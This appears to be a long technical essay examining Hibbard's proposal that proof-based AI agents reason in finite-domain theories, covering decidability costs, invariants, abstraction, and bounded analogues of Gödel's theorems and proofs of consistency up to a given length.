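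A better approach is to drop *T* and rely on the finite number of states. Like the eight-state example, a deterministic world with *S* states starts to repeat itself within *S* steps, so "never" means "not within the first *S* steps". A trillion years is far too short to cover *S* steps, because *S* is 2^(10¹²⁴) and Hibbard allows only 5 × 10⁶¹ steps. But the theory can avoid listing the steps by using a predicate for "the world can get from this state to that one", which is a finite table.

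Chance makes things only slightly harder. Suppose each press of the button has an independent 9/10 chance of shutting the door. No number of presses guarantees that the door will shut, but the probability that it is still open after *n* presses is 1/10ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. In a finite world, an event will happen with probability one if it remains possible from every state the world can reach before it happens. Checking this condition involves only finitely many states, even though the condition sets no deadline for the event.

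This defence works only if the number of states stays fixed. A universe that keeps gaining states, as Lloyd's formula implies, may never repeat itself. So an agent with an open-ended goal needs a limit on states that holds for all time, like the one that Krauss and Starkman derive from constant dark energy, while an agent with a deadline needs only a limit that covers Hibbard's trillion years.

### Who checks the equations

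Nobody can write out tables of this size, so Hibbard says the agent's theory must define its functions and predicates by equations and procedures, which serve as shorthand for lists of values. For example, the agent doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, because a short program can add any two.

With tables, consistency takes care of itself. A table gives exactly one value for each input, so it always describes a function. Equations carry no such guarantee. Take a theory with three objects and the axiom that each object has a partner other than itself, whose partner is the original object:

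*partner*(*x*) ≠ *x*, and *partner*(*partner*(*x*)) = *x*.

Three objects cannot form pairs, so no function satisfies the axiom, and the theory is inconsistent and proves every statement. With four objects, the same axiom would be consistent. The mistake is easy to see in a theory this small, but nobody could find a similar mistake by going through the cases in a theory with 2^(10¹²⁴) objects and hundreds of interlocking equations.

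Hibbard's choice of programming language avoids this problem, though he doesn't present it as a solution. He models agents and environments as programs that have a fixed amount of memory, repeat each loop a preset number of times, and contain no functions that call themselves. Such a program always halts, and it produces the same output when given the same input and random numbers. If the theory defines all its functions by programs like this, each definition describes exactly one function, and the theory has a model.

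The program may still compute a different function from the one the designers intended. Hibbard accepts that someone has to verify the equations and procedures, but says this is no different from verifying any other algorithm in an AI system and has nothing to do with Gödel. He is right about Gödel, but verifying algorithms is a large part of what the proofs in a proof-based agent were supposed to do. If the theory contains a wrong procedure as an axiom, every proof that uses it inherits the error.

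At first the human designers do the checking, and they can use all of ordinary mathematics, including PA. Once the agent starts to improve its own program, it has to check the changes itself. Hibbard says that these questions would be decidable with unlimited computing resources, but that a real agent may find no proof. He therefore suggests that the agent also test algorithms on samples of inputs until the probability of an error falls below a preset threshold.

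Sampling finds common errors much more easily than rare ones. If an algorithm fails on one input in a thousand, 3,000 random tests will miss the fault only about 5 per cent of the time. If it fails on one input in 10³⁰, no feasible number of random tests is likely to find the fault. An agent that searches hard for inputs with unusually good results may well run into those rare failures. Sampling can be a sensible way to build software, but it doesn't provide the certainty that is the reason for using a proof-based agent.

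### A complete theory and an incomplete agent

In the paper, Hibbard concludes that the theory is "decidable, consistent and complete" and that agents can use it to avoid the logical problems of PA. In the book, he concedes that an agent with limited memory and speed may be unable to eliminate the quantifiers, so it has to search for proofs from the axioms, and for some sentences it will find none. He writes that there "may be no decision procedure available to the agent" and that what it can prove may be incomplete.

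The paper and the book do not contradict each other. The theory is complete, but the set of sentences that a particular machine proves is smaller. Hibbard points out that this set is finite, so its incompleteness follows without Gödel's first theorem.

If the theory is consistent, the agent never proves a contradiction, because everything it proves is a theorem, however few theorems it finds. This assumes that the hardware works and that the axioms have a model. The agent does lose completeness and decidability, two of the paper's three claimed advantages. When the cautious agent described earlier finds no proof, it takes its default action. It then misses an opportunity but does no harm, as long as the default is harmless. But in an emergency, doing nothing may be the worst choice.

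### Why Gödel's second theorem does not apply

To express its own consistency, a theory needs a code for every proof. It has infinitely many proofs, but a finite domain has only finitely many objects to serve as codes. In the coding described above, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 270, so the theory of the three-element field cannot refer to that formula, let alone to a proof.

For the same reason, the theory cannot state, for all sentences, the derivability conditions that the standard proof of the second theorem relies on. Hibbard adds that an agent may produce a proof piece by piece without holding all of it in memory, so it can prove sentences whose proofs have no code in the theory. He mentions Dan Willard's work on theories weaker than PA that can prove their own consistency, but those theories have infinite domains. He reports that he could find no analogue of Gödel's theorems for finite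 domains, although related results exist for proofs of limited length.

So Hibbard is right that the second theorem does not apply, but it is less clear what the agent gains from this. An agent that reasons in PA can state that PA is consistent but cannot prove it, and an agent with a finite-domain theory cannot even state the corresponding claim about all proofs in its theory. Neither agent can therefore prove that its own reasoning is free of contradictions. Hibbard describes the finite theory as "known to be consistent", but this knowledge belongs to the designers, who look at the theory from outside.

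The best reply is that the agent may never need such a proof. Proving that the agent in the room presses its button within four steps only required following the transitions from state to state. If an agent can settle every question that matters to it this way, it does not need a statement of its own consistency. Hibbard extends the claim to any successor the agent builds, but following the transitions is much harder there.

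### A consistent theory of the wrong world

At the end of the 2014 paper, Hibbard says that agents in our universe have more serious problems than logical ones. He names inaccurate models of the environment and limited memory and speed. A finite-domain theory does not make a model more accurate, and the way Hibbard's agent learns about the world shows how easily its model can be false.

The agent considers all programs that could have produced its observations. Each program's score is the probability it assigns to the observations multiplied by 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, which favors shorter programs. The agent adopts the program with the highest score as its model.

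Suppose that a button fails at random once in a hundred presses, and that the agent has pressed it 50 times without a failure. This happens about 60 per cent of the time. The agent compares two programs. According to program A, the button always works. According to program B, which is 10 bits longer, it fails with probability 1/100. A assigns probability 1 to the 50 successes, and B assigns them 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. The extra 10 bits also divide B's score by 1,024, so A's score is about 1,700 times higher.

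The agent now builds a finite-domain theory on program A. The theory is consistent, complete and decidable, and it proves that the next hundred presses will all work. The real probability of that is about 37 per cent. The first failure will rule out A and the agent will switch to B, but by then it may already have bet something valuable on the button working.

Hibbard shows that, under certain conditions, the best-scoring model comes to behave very much like the true one as the history gets longer. But he also points out that the true model of the agent and its surroundings has far more states than there are Planck times in a trillion years. The agent will therefore never see more than a tiny fraction of the states its theory describes, and the convergence is too slow to be of practical use.

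### Hibbard's doubts about proof-based agents

Because of these problems, Hibbard doesn't recommend building proof-based agents. "Logical certainty is an illusion", he writes, because a proof about the environment depends on prior probabilities that the agent has to assume before it observes anything. It also depends on the agent's physical memory, which can become corrupted. He notes that AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and he cites Sunehag and Hutter's criticism that logical reasoning is far less efficient than probabilistic methods in the real world. His own designs maximise expected utility. He would estimate their risk of failure and try to reduce it, because he sees very little chance of proving them ethical.

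Hibbard's argument about finite domains applies only to agents that act on proofs, which he says should use a theory with a finite model. One can accept this and still think he undervalues proof. A proof about the world is only as reliable as its premises, but a valid proof adds no errors, whereas an approximate calculation from the same premises may. This advantage is greatest when the premises are exact, as they are for a short piece of source code.

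Hibbard also makes an exception for pure mathematics. Proofs in PA require no observations, so his doubts about priors do not affect them. An agent that serves people may search for such proofs if asked, without having to adopt PA as the theory on which it acts. A PA proof is a finite string of symbols, which the agent can check step by step. The agent could even print Euclid's proof that for every number there is a larger prime, although the theory that guides its actions has a largest number and so refutes that statement.

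## Whether the agent can run the decision procedure

A decision procedure can exist and still be useless to the agent. Any finite set of questions has a trivial decision procedure, a table of all the answers, which a simple machine can consult as fast as it reads the question. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, conclude from this that running time alone is a poor measure of how hard a finite problem is, because the size of the machine also has to be counted. So we learn little about the agent from the decidability of a finite-domain theory until we know how much time and memory the decision takes.

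### The cost of going through the cases

If each object in the domain is a string of *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ objects, and a sentence with *q* quantifiers expands to 2^(*nq*) cases. The agent with the door and the button needed only 32 checks, but a cautious agent will often want to prove a sentence such as "for every state there is an action such that, for every disturbance, the next state is safe." With 64 bits each for the state, the action and the disturbance, that sentence expands to 2¹⁹² cases, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

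A machine that checks 10¹⁸ cases per second would finish one 64-bit quantifier in 18 seconds. Two quantifiers would take about 10¹³ years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe, and three would take about 2 × 10³² years.

If the agent runs nested loops instead of writing out the expansion, it has to store only the current value of each variable. For three 64-bit variables, this takes 192 bits plus a little bookkeeping, far less than the full expansion. A loop for "there exists" can stop at the first success, and a loop for "for all" can stop at the first failure. But confirming that something holds for all values requires checking every value, so the loops save no time in the worst case.

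If the variables range over states of the whole world, the agent doesn't even have enough memory, since it is only a part of that world. Any theory the agent can use has to omit most of the world.

### Two objects are enough

Large domains are not the root of the problem, because a quantifier over 64-bit objects is equivalent to 64 quantifiers over single bits. Consider a theory with just two objects, true and false. Its sentences are quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that exactly one of *x* and *y* is true". (This one is true, since *y* can be the opposite of *x*.)

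Deciding which of these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Our problem is in this class because the nested loops need only that much memory. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for deciding truth over two objects would therefore give us a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

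Hibbard's idea of using procedures as shorthand can make formulas harder to decide, because a short procedure can generate a formula exponentially longer than itself. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) includes a proof that deciding the truth of formulas in this compressed form is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Here the nested loops no longer save memory, since a formula with 2ⁿ quantified bits needs 2ⁿ bits just to store their current values.

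### Halting with a finite memory

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt, but an algorithm can decide this for all programs with a fixed amount of memory.

An *n*-bit program here is one whose instructions and everything it stores while running together fit into *n* bits. It may also read a text it cannot change, which does not count towards the limit, although the program's current position in the text does. On a given text, the program has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must be repeating itself, like the agent with eight states, and will never halt. A decider can therefore find out whether the program halts by simulating it for 2ⁿ steps. This takes about 2*n* bits, *n* for the simulation and about *n* for the step counter, plus a small fixed amount for the decider's own instructions.

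Could a cleverer decider manage with *n* bits? Suppose that *H* is an *n*-bit program that reads the text of any *n*-bit program *P*. It answers "yes" if *P* halts when *P* reads its own text, and "no" if *P* then runs forever. Now change the two endings of *H*. Where *H* would answer "yes", the new program *D* enters an endless loop. Where *H* would answer "no", *D* halts. The new endings need no more room than the old ones, so *D* is also an *n*-bit program. Let *D* read its own text:

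- If *H* answers "yes" about *D*, then *D* loops forever, so the answer is wrong.
- If *H* answers "no" about *D*, then *D* halts, so the answer is wrong again.

So no *n*-bit program decides halting for all *n*-bit programs. An agent with about twice the memory can decide whether *D* halts, if it has time for 2ⁿ steps, but the same construction produces a bigger program whose halting that agent can't decide.

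Hibbard calls the difficulties of an agent with finite memory "quite different from the theoretical problems" that Gödel's second theorem raises. They do differ in that they don't threaten the theory's consistency. But the argument about *D* is Turing's argument with a memory limit added, and is closely related to Gödel's. Manuel Blum proved a counterpart for time in 1966, showing that deciding whether a program halts within a certain time takes at least that much time for infinitely many inputs. Stockmeyer and Meyer observe that such a limit immediately makes the problem decidable, but that the proof that it is hard parallels the proof that the unlimited problem is undecidable.

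### Short sentences and enormous circuits

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht found the same thing in arithmetic in 1967. He considered sentences about addition, multiplication and exponentiation in which every quantifier has an upper limit. The limit can be a number like 3^(2⁵), which is short to write but equals about 2 × 10¹⁵. Each sentence concerns finitely many numbers, so checking every case settles it, as in a finite-domain theory. But Ehrenfeucht showed that any circuits that decide these sentences, built from gates that each combine two bits into one, must grow exponentially with the length of the sentence.

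The argument starts from functions that turn *n* bits into a single bit. There are far more such functions than small circuits, so some need exponentially many gates. Arithmetic with limited quantifiers can define the function that needs the most gates (the first in some fixed order, if several tie) in a formula whose length is only proportional to *n*. A circuit that decides all sentences of that length therefore computes this function too, so it must be about as large as the smallest circuit for the function. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare this to Berry's paradox about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase that names the integer in eighteen.

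For at least one decidable theory, exponential growth already makes the decision problem infeasible for sentences of a few hundred symbols. The theory is WS1S, which is about the natural numbers and finite sets of them. Its sentences can use successor, order and membership in a set, but cannot add two variables. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot showed around 1960 that it is decidable. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved the infeasibility result, which first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis and which they published in a journal in 2002. Using an alphabet of 63 symbols, they showed that a circuit that correctly decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Even with gates the size of protons, it would not fit into the known universe. A circuit that may use random bits, and only has to be right with probability 2/3, also needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of up to 614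 symbols.

WS1S has an infinite domain, but Ehrenfeucht's result shows that finite ranges alone would not make such questions easy. A better reason for optimism is that the bound applies to circuits that decide every sentence up to a given length. A single gate with a constant output can decide any one sentence, although whoever builds it must already know the answer. An agent only has to decide the sentences that matter for its choices, and those may be among the easy ones.

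### Which of these limits are proved

The results on halting, arithmetic with limited quantifiers and WS1S are theorems that depend on no unproved assumption, and so is the result that compressed formulas require exponential memory. For ordinary quantified Boolean formulas, nobody has proved that polynomial time is insufficient. The figure of 6 × 10⁵⁷ cases applies to one particular method, and another method might need far less computation.

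If a formula contains only "there exists" quantifiers, deciding whether it is true is the satisfiability problem, SAT. Whether SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which is still open. If it does, the sentence about states, actions and disturbances can be decided in polynomial time, provided that each single case can be checked in polynomial time. The algorithm would replace the quantifiers with quick computations one at a time, starting with the innermost, and this works for any fixed number of quantifiers. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but they are very far from a proof. In 2002, Stockmeyer and Meyer knew of no lower bound above about three gates per input bit for any problem in NP, the class that contains SAT.

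Researchers used to base numerical estimates on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes 2^(*εn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *ε* above zero. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or their negations by "or". OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Lance Fortnow wrote about it two days later in "The Exponential Time Refutation", on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic also published its own refutation. The exponent in the new running time is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Any estimate of the agent's workload that rested on the hypothesis no longer stands.

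A somewhat lower estimate usually takes its place. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990 that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) steps, for any *ε* above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict it. The paper shows that many of the old estimates survive under this weaker hypothesis, with an exponent that is smaller by an arbitrarily small amount. This hypothesis is also unproven, and the paper discusses what could replace it if it fails.

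The refutation gives the agent no usable speed-up. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats that of the best older algorithms. Even with his improvements to the algorithm, the formula must have about 2⁴²⁰ clauses in a favourable case, counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. That is about 3 × 10¹²⁶ clauses, more than the number of bits in Hibbard's universe.

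### Invariants

All these limits concern the worst case. Engineers who verify a real system try to avoid going through its states by looking for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction on the number of steps, the invariant then holds in every state the system can reach.

Suppose an *n*-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, keeping only the last *n* binary digits, so it goes from 2ⁿ − 2 back to 0. A valve opens if the counter ever reaches 5, and the agent wants to prove that the valve will never open.

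The obvious candidate for an invariant is "the counter does not show 5". It holds at the start, but the steps do not preserve it, because 3 has this property too, and after 3 comes 5. The agent needs a stronger property, and "the last binary digit is 0" will do:

1. The counter starts at 0, and the last digit of 0 is 0.
2. Adding 2 never changes the last digit, and neither does dropping digits at the front. So if the last digit is 0 before a step, it is 0 after the step.
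3. In binary, 5 is 101, which ends in 1. So the counter never shows 5.

The proof is the same whether the counter has 3 bits or 3,000. Verifying the second step case by case would take 2ⁿ checks for an n-bit counter, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits.

PA has induction as an axiom, but the finite-domain theories above do not. Since induction over the reachable states is true in the model and the theory is complete, the theory already proves every instance of it, though perhaps only by listing all the states. The designers can add these instances as axioms, which produces no new theorems but makes many proofs much shorter. The choice of definitions has a similar effect. Proving that adding 2 leaves the last digit unchanged takes a few lines if the axioms define addition digit by digit, but 2ⁿ look-ups if they give addition as a table. Hibbard mentions that equations and procedures may allow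 "short cuts" of this kind, but does not work one out.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. The set of all reachable states is always an invariant, but its description may be far too long to use. There is some reason to think that some safe systems have no short invariant. The statement that an invariant exists needs only two quantifiers ("there is an invariant such that, for every state, a step preserves it"), whereas deciding whether a system can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. If every safe system had a short invariant, all of PSPACE would reduce to questions with two quantifiers. Hardly anyone expects that, but nobody has ruled it out.

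### Abstraction into fewer states

We can also save work by treating many states as one. The agent with the door and the button has eight states, but its memory alone determines whether it presses and what its memory will be next. To prove that it presses within four steps, we can ignore the door and check four states instead of eight. Dropping an irrelevant bit halves the number of states, so dropping 40 bits from a 64-bit state leaves about 17 million states, which an ordinary computer can check in well under a minute. But which bits are irrelevant depends on the question, and we have to keep the door if we want to ask whether it will be shut.

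The counter has an abstraction with two states, even and odd. Even leads to even and odd leads to odd, so from 0 the counter never reaches an odd number. A poor choice of groups, such as splitting a 3-bit counter into "0 to 3" and "4 to 7", would not have worked. From the first group, the counter can stay in the group (by going from 0 to 2) or move to the second (by going from 2 to 4). The second group contains 5, so the abstract system seems able to open the valve, although the real counter only shows 0, 2, 4 and 6. If an abstraction includes every transition that the real system can make, a proof that something never happens carries over to the real system, but a failure in the abstract system may be a false alarm.

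Abstraction can even reduce an infinite domain to finitely many states. *Bounded situation calculus action theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2016) studies theories of action in which infinitely many objects exist, but any one situation involves only a limited number of them. The theories are written in the situation calculus, a logical language for worlds that change through actions. It describes a situation by fluents, predicates whose truth can change, such as "item *x* is at location *l*". A theory is bounded if, in every situation that the actions can bring about, each fluent holds of at most a fixed number of objects or combinations of objects.

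One example is a warehouse with *k* storage places and a shipping dock. A new item can arrive only if the dock is empty, a robot can move an item only to a free place, and an item can leave only from the dock. The warehouse starts empty, and the arrival and movement rules never put two items in the same place, so by induction the warehouse never holds more than *k* + 1 items. Over time, though, an unlimited number of different items can pass through it.

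To verify such a theory, De Giacomo and colleagues treat two situations as the same abstract state if they differ only in which objects play which roles. For example, a warehouse with two storage places and a dock has only eight patterns of full and empty locations, whichever items are there. They state properties in a rich language for describing change over time, which can also express some statements that follow an object from one situation to the next. They prove that a suitable finite system of abstract states satisfies exactly the same formulas in this language as the original theory.

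So an agent can have a decision procedure without a finite domain. It can be enough to limit how many facts hold at once, which may be easier to justify than limiting how many objects exist. Designers can impose such a limit by forbidding actions that would exceed it, as a phone blocks new photos when its storage is full. The agent must then also be able to free up space, or it may get stuck. Another option is to let facts lapse after a fixed number of steps, on the grounds that real agents forget what they do not use. But the verification problem is EXPTIME-complete, so solving it provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

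### What a search for proofs leaves unproved

If the agent cannot go through the cases and knows no suitable invariant or abstraction, it has to search for a proof from the axioms. A blind search is hopeless because an alphabet of 63 symbols gives about 10¹⁸⁰ strings of length 100. The agent therefore needs good guidance for the search, or another program has to supply the proof. Checking a proof is fast, since the time depends on the proof's length and not on the number of objects.

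Some true sentences have no short proof. If every sentence in a complete theory had a proof or refutation within some limit that depends on the sentence's length, we could decide the theory by trying all strings up to that limit. So if deciding a theory takes a very long time, some of its proofs or refutations must be very long. Meyer proved in 1972 that the time needed to decide WS1S eventually outgrows every fixed stack of exponentials (2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) and so on), so its longest necessary proofs outgrow them too. For quantified Boolean formulas, the corresponding claim is again conditional. If every true formula had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal PSPACE.

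When a search ends without a proof, the agent cannot tell whether the sentence is false, has only long proofs, or has a short proof that the search missed. A refutation would settle the matter, but it may also be too long to find. So the agent must not treat a failed search as evidence of danger or of safety.

We can see the drawback by changing the 64-bit counter. Instead of adding 2, each step now scrambles all 64 digits with a fixed procedure, like a cipher, that never sends two different numbers to the same number. Starting from 0, the counter runs through a cycle of numbers and returns to 0. If the scrambling behaves like a random rearrangement, this cycle has a one-half chance of containing 5, so about half of all such counters are safe. But there may be no simpler way to prove a counter safe than to go through its whole cycle and check that 5 never appears, which will typically take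 more than 10¹⁸ steps. An agent with a smaller proof budget will reject the safe counters along with the unsafe ones.

If the agent is building the counter, it can choose the one that adds 2, because that one has a three-step proof. It has no such choice with machinery it finds in the world, or with certain short sentences about its own proofs that it can never assert.

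## Gödel's and Löb's theorems for proofs of bounded length

Hibbard reports that he was "unable to find any analog" of Gödel's theorems for finite domains. In one sense none exists, because a finite-domain theory is complete and so has no undecidable sentences. But an agent can't use a proof that exceeds its proof budget, the length of the longest proof it can search for or check. Gödel's first theorem does have an analogue for what a theory can prove in at most *n* symbols, and it holds in finite domains too.

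### A true sentence with no short proof

Gödel's sentence *G* is equivalent to the statement that *G* has no proof. Its bounded counterpart d(*n*) is the statement that d(*n*) has no proof of length at most *n*. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) describes the use of d(*n*) in theories of arithmetic, but the construction also works in a finite-domain theory if the domain is large enough.

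Let *F* be a finite-domain theory about the numbers from 0 to *N*. It has a binary numeral for each number, and predicates for "*x* + *y* = *z*" and "*x* × *y* = *z*". Its axioms are true of these numbers and fix the model, and a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom.

To refer to its own proofs, *F* needs a number as a code for each string of symbols. An alphabet of 63 symbols gives roughly 10¹⁷⁹⁹ strings of up to 1,000 symbols. *N* has to be larger still, because *F* expresses "this string is a proof" by stating that a record of a successful check exists, and that record also needs a code. Even so, 10¹⁷⁹⁹ has only about 6,000 binary digits, and Hibbard's theory, with up to 2^(10¹²⁴) objects, has more than enough for these codes.

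We can now build d(*n*):

1. Take any formula with one free variable, and replace the variable with the name of the formula's own code. Call this applying the formula to itself.
2. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "no string of at most *n* symbols is an *F*-proof of the sentence that results from applying formula *x* to itself".
3. Let *b* be the code of *B*(*x*), and let d(*n*) be the sentence *B*(*b*).

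Applying *B* to itself gives *B*(*b*), so d(*n*) is true exactly when *F* has no proof of d(*n*) with at most *n* symbols.

If d(*n*) were false, *F* would have a proof of it with at most *n* symbols. But the axioms of *F* are true in the model and its rules of inference preserve truth, so d(*n*) would be true, a contradiction. Therefore d(*n*) is true and has no proof of *n* symbols or fewer. Since *F* is complete, it proves d(*n*), but only by a longer proof. One such proof goes through all the strings of up to *n* symbols and shows that none of them is a proof of d(*n*), so its length is exponential in *n*. Whether *F* has a much shorter proof depends on its axioms.

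If the designers added d(*n*) to *F* as an axiom, the new theory would prove d(*n*) in one line. But d(*n*) is only about proofs in *F*, and the new theory has more proofs. The version of d(*n*) about proofs in the new theory again has no short proof there.

### A sentence the agent never asserts

A sentence about coded proofs doesn't limit everything the agent can prove, because the agent can also produce proofs too long to have a code, as Hibbard objects.

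We can meet this objection by referring to what the agent asserts, no matter how it arrived there. Consider the sentence *a*: "this agent never asserts this sentence". The argument below comes from neither Hibbard nor Pudlák, and it depends on four assumptions:

- The agent and its surroundings form a deterministic system with finitely many states, and the theory correctly describes how each state leads to the next.
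- Asserting a sentence is a definite event, such as placing the whole sentence in an output register, and the register has room for *a*.
- The theory has codes for sentences as long as *a*, and it can express "the agent never asserts *x*". One way is to state that there is a set of states that contains the starting state, that no transition leaves, and in which the agent never asserts *x*. This is an invariant like the one for the counter and the valve.
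- The agent asserts only sentences that are true in the model. This is the case if it asserts only what it has proved, its axioms are true, and its hardware works.

The theory has to describe the agent's program, which contains the theory's axioms. This is possible because a program can reconstruct its own text, using much the same trick that lets d(*n*) refer to itself.

If the agent asserted *a*, then *a* would be false, but by the last assumption the agent never asserts a falsehood. So the agent never asserts *a*, which means that *a* is true. The theory is complete and proves *a*, and we can assert it, but this agent can't. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the proof or on whether the agent ever stored all of it. The agent could even work through the argument itself, as long as it didn't assert the last line.

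Giving the agent more memory doesn't remove this limitation, because an agent with a larger memory is a different agent. It may assert *a*, but there is a new sentence about what it never asserts. Similarly, a larger machine could decide whether the program *D* halts.

Hibbard is right that any finite set of theorems is incomplete, but this is a much weaker result. A finite list of theorems about the three-element field must leave out most of the sentences 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 and so on, because nearly all of them are too long to write down. If a particular one is missing, we can usually add it. By contrast, d(*n*) is short. Apart from the digits of *n*, it hardly changes as *n* grows, so for large *n* it takes up a tiny part of the proof budget. We can't repair the agent's list of assertions by adding *a*, because *a* becomes false as soon as the agent asserts it.

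Hibbard could reply that neither sentence has anything to do with the agent's goals, so the agent loses nothing by asserting neither. This is a fair reply for these two sentences, but similar sentences arise when the agent tries to prove which action it will take. The agent also has more obvious reasons to want to prove that its own reasoning contains no contradiction.

### The price of proving consistency up to *n*

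The bounded consistency statement Con(*n*) for a theory *T* is the sentence that no *T*-proof of length at most *n* ends in a contradiction. Length here means the number of symbols, which Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes from the number of steps. Only finitely many candidate proofs have at most *n* symbols, whereas a proof with ten steps can be arbitrarily long, because each step can contain a formula of any length.

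Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that if *T* is consistent, even a very weak theory can prove Con(*n*) by checking every candidate proof of a contradiction up to length *n*. But the number of candidates is exponential in *n*. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how much shorter a proof in *T* itself could be.

His lower bound adapts Gödel's own argument, and Friedman (2017), in *774*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, sets it out again. Suppose that whenever *T* has a proof of *m* symbols, it can prove in *h*(*m*) symbols that this proof exists. Choose *m* so that *h*(*m*) is about *n*. The argument uses the sentence d(*m*) for *T*:

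1. Suppose *T* has a proof of d(*m*) with at most *m* symbols. Then *T* can prove in about *n* symbols that this proof exists.
2. From d(*m*) itself, *T* can derive in a few more symbols that no such proof exists.
3. Together these make a contradiction of roughly *n* symbols. So if *T* has no contradiction of that length, d(*m*) has no proof of length *m* or less, and is therefore true.
4. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it has a short proof of "if Con(*n*), then d(*m*)".
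5. If *T* could prove Con(*n*) in clearly fewer than *m* symbols, it could therefore prove d(*m*) within *m* symbols, which is impossible if *T* is consistent.

So a proof of Con(*n*) needs at least about *m* symbols, and this bound depends on how fast *h* grows. In 1979 Friedman took *h* to be squaring and applied it twice, which gave a bound of *n*^(1/4). The newer version applies it once and gives √*n*. He now thinks *h* grows only slightly faster than *m* itself, so the bound should be nearly linear, and he credits Pudlák with working this out in the 1980s.

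Pudlák states the general result that for every theory in a broad class, there is some *e* above 0 such that every proof of Con(*n*) has at least *n*^*e* symbols. For proof systems with a rule that introduces a name for an object once its existence is proved, he gives the sharper bound of *n*/(log *n*)², up to a constant factor. When *n* is a million, the three bounds are about 32, 1,000 and 2,500 symbols, ignoring constant factors.

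All of them are well below *n*. A proof of d(*n*) must be longer than *n*, but nothing here shows the same for Con(*n*), so an agent might be able to prove, within its budget, that no proof within its budget leads to a contradiction.

For very large *n*, the bounds still imply that any proof is too long to write down. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites the sharper bound in reply to Timothy Chow, who had asked about the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Again ignoring the constant, PA needs about 10²⁹⁵ symbols to prove this statement. A theory that proves Con(PA) needs little more than the thousand binary digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because it can substitute that number into the general statement.

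Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound by the same substitution. If a consistent *T* proved its own consistency, it could prove each Con(*n*) in about log *n* symbols. For large *n* this is less than *n*^*e*, which contradicts the bound. Pudlák remarks that one could therefore call the bound the finite Gödel theorem.

### Why the price is only polynomial

Friedman also asked whether polynomial length is enough, and Pudlák showed that it is for finitely axiomatized, sequential theories. A theory is sequential, roughly, if it can code every finite sequence of its objects as a single object. With the naming rule above, even linear length is enough. PA and the usual set theory have infinitely many axioms, but polynomial length is enough for them too.

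The usual way to show that a theory is consistent is to define truth for its sentences, check that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, and conclude that 0 = 1 has no proof. A consistent theory of this kind can't define truth for all its own sentences. But a proof of at most *n* symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and the theory can define truth for those. The resulting argument doesn't require checking proofs one by one, and its length, including the truth definition, grows only polynomially with *n*.

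None of these results is directly about Hibbard's theories. The "finite domain" in Pudlák's title refers to limits on the lengths of proofs and computations, and he himself suggests that "exponential domain" might be more precise. His theories all extend S₂¹, a weak theory from the family known as bounded arithmetic. In S₂¹ every number has a larger one, so none of his theories has a finite model. A finite domain also could not satisfy the requirement for sequential theories, because even a single object can form infinitely many sequences of different lengths.

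In a finite-domain theory like *F*, Con(*n*) is true and has a proof, provided the domain is large enough to express it. The length of the shortest proof depends on the axioms. If they give addition and multiplication only as tables, the theory may have no better way to prove a statement about all strings of up to *n* symbols than to check each string. The steps that must be short in Friedman's argument are then long, as are the steps in Pudlák's truth definition. If the designers add induction and define addition digit by digit, which the agent needs for practical proofs anyway, both arguments should carry over as long as all the numbers involved stay well below *N*. This extension is plausible but not a theorem.

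### Stronger theories and P versus NP

A theory that has short proofs of its own consistency up to *n* may not have short proofs of a stronger theory's consistency up to *n*. For theories *S* and *T* in his class, Pudlák conjectures that if *T* proves that *S* is consistent, then no polynomial in *n* bounds the length of *S*'s shortest proofs of *T*'s Con(*n*). The standard example of such a *T* is *S* plus the axiom Con(*S*). A weaker conjecture is that every *S* has at least one *T* for which no such bound exists. If either conjecture is true, an agent will find it much harder to prove consistency up to *n* for a successor with stronger axioms than for its own reasoning.

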